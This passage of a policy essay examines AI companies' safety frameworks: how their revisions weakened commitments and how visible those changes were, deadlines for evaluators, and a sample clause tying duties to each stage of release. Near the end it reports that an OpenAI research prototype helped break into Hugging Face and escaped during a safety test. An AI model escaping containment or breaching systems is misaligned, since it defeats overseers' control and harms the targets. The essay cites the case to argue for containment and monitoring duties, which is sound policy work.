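Zhu then checked whether a reader could have learned of each change from the company's own account of the revision. For the eight revisions that had such an account, readers couldn't have fully identified 64% of the material changes. The accounts mentioned about half of those, but only in general terms. Readers couldn't have fully identified 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones. For example, Google removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

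AI models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Two other models checked a sample and disagreed with about a quarter of the final codes for how fully a company had announced a change. They agreed much more closely with the codes for whether commitments had weakened, so that finding is probably more reliable.

Karnofsky would answer that a weaker commitment can be better. He believes Anthropic's old policy would have required it to protect its models against state-backed thieves, possibly within two years, and that the company could have done so only by pausing or slowing nearly to a pause. He preferred to drop a promise the company wouldn't keep. A critic writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* regretted the loss of hard commitments but agreed that giving them up openly was better than breaking them silently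 later.

That is a fair answer to the 75% figure, because Zhu measured whether commitments became weaker, not whether they became unwise. But it doesn't address the finding about visibility. Karnofsky asked critics to judge companies by their "publicly visible progress", and outsiders can't do that if they don't know what has changed. Readers of Anthropic's long explanation of its 2026 revision still couldn't fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes.

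A more basic difficulty with using Karnofsky's argument to defend this omission is that it concerns things nobody knows yet, such as how dangerous a capability is or which safeguards will work. A company knows when its first customer logs in. It can call its danger thresholds provisional and still say whether a customer trial counts as deployment.

In an earlier primer for the Carnegie Endowment, published in September 2024, Karnofsky described "if-then commitments", which depend less on release dates. A company promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability. Because the capability triggers the obligation, the company can't avoid it by relabelling a release. But the company has to test for the capability at some point, and the commitment still needs to specify when.

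Karnofsky's account of Anthropic also describes how unclear wording caused trouble inside the company. Staff who had to meet one of its security standards, and had every chance to ask what it meant, disagreed about what it required. Some thought that even sophisticated employees with authorised access must be unable to steal a model's weights, while others thought the standard was lower.

### What a precise line can cost

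Precise terms also have drawbacks. Karnofsky warns that when people think a rule is unreasonable, they work hard to meet its letter and neglect its purpose. He also says that Anthropic's strict thresholds put pressure on its risk assessments, because concluding that a model had crossed one could have obliged the company to stop development. He felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call.

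If a pledge defines deployment as public access and every duty starts there, a company has a reason to keep a model in private trials or internal use for longer, where outsiders see less of it. It is unclear whether any company has done this. The risk is a good reason not to make public access the only trigger, but it doesn't justify having no trigger.

A launch-day deadline may also produce thin reports, though Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was thin without one.

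Clear timing can't make the testing thorough either. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the nonprofit SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before public release, but got four and had to reduce the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Everyone in this case knew what "before release" meant, so a better definition would not have added any time.

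Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators get so little time because the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

Defining a term also doesn't give anyone the power to act on a breach. The companies that never published a framework after Seoul broke a clear promise, but the pledge has no penalty for doing so. California does have penalties, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a company's own framework.

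SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks. Zhu found that readers couldn't fully identify 60% of the changes in revisions made before the law took effect, and 67% of the changes in revisions made after. There are too few revisions to say that the law made no difference, but they show no sign that it helped. A company can explain why it changed its framework without listing what it changed.

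### A sample clause

A pledge can avoid some of these problems by attaching a different duty to each stage of release, so that a company gains less by holding a model at any one of them. A short version might read:

> Before our staff put a new model's output into our code, products or research, we will test whether it stays within its instructions and whether it sabotages its work. We will send the results and test dates to a named government testing body within seven days. Before anyone outside the company uses the model, except people we have engaged only to evaluate it, we will finish all the dangerous-capability tests in our safety framework. On the day that access begins, we will publish the date we finished them. By the first day that anyone can sign up for the model, or that more than 1,000 outsiders have access, we will publish the test results, the version tested, and the name and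 access dates of each outside tester. These duties apply whatever we call the release. A version with changed weights counts as a new model unless it scores within two percentage points of the last fully tested version on every test and we publish those scores. If we miss a date, we will say so publicly within seven days.

The numbers are arbitrary, and a company might reasonably choose others, but it should choose them before it has a model to launch. The clause would score well on the five-part test, though the public would still have to trust the government body to read the internal test results. The clause also sets no minimum time for outside testing, so SecureBio could still get only four days.

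Gemini 4 Carbon is a hard case because its first users, a group of cyber defenders, were neither the public nor just testers. They used it on real software, so Google would have had to finish its dangerous-capability tests before they got access. The full results would have been due by 10 November 2026 at the latest, when Google opened the model to the public.

The test results might have been due sooner. More than 1,000 people could easily have had access through the 650 partners in Google's Fairwind Program, but only Google knows how many did and when. A company could also stop at 999 users and keep its results private for months, which is the kind of gaming Karnofsky warns about. That would delay the report, but the company would still have had to finish the tests before the first of those users got access.

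The clause works much less well for the OpenAI research prototype that helped break into Hugging Face. The duties for limited and public access would never have applied, because OpenAI didn't plan to release the model. If researchers had only tested it and never used its output in their work, the duty for internal use wouldn't have applied either. Moving that trigger to the end of training would not have helped, because the model escaped during a safety test. Only a separate duty to contain and monitor models, whether or not they are deployed, would cover this case.
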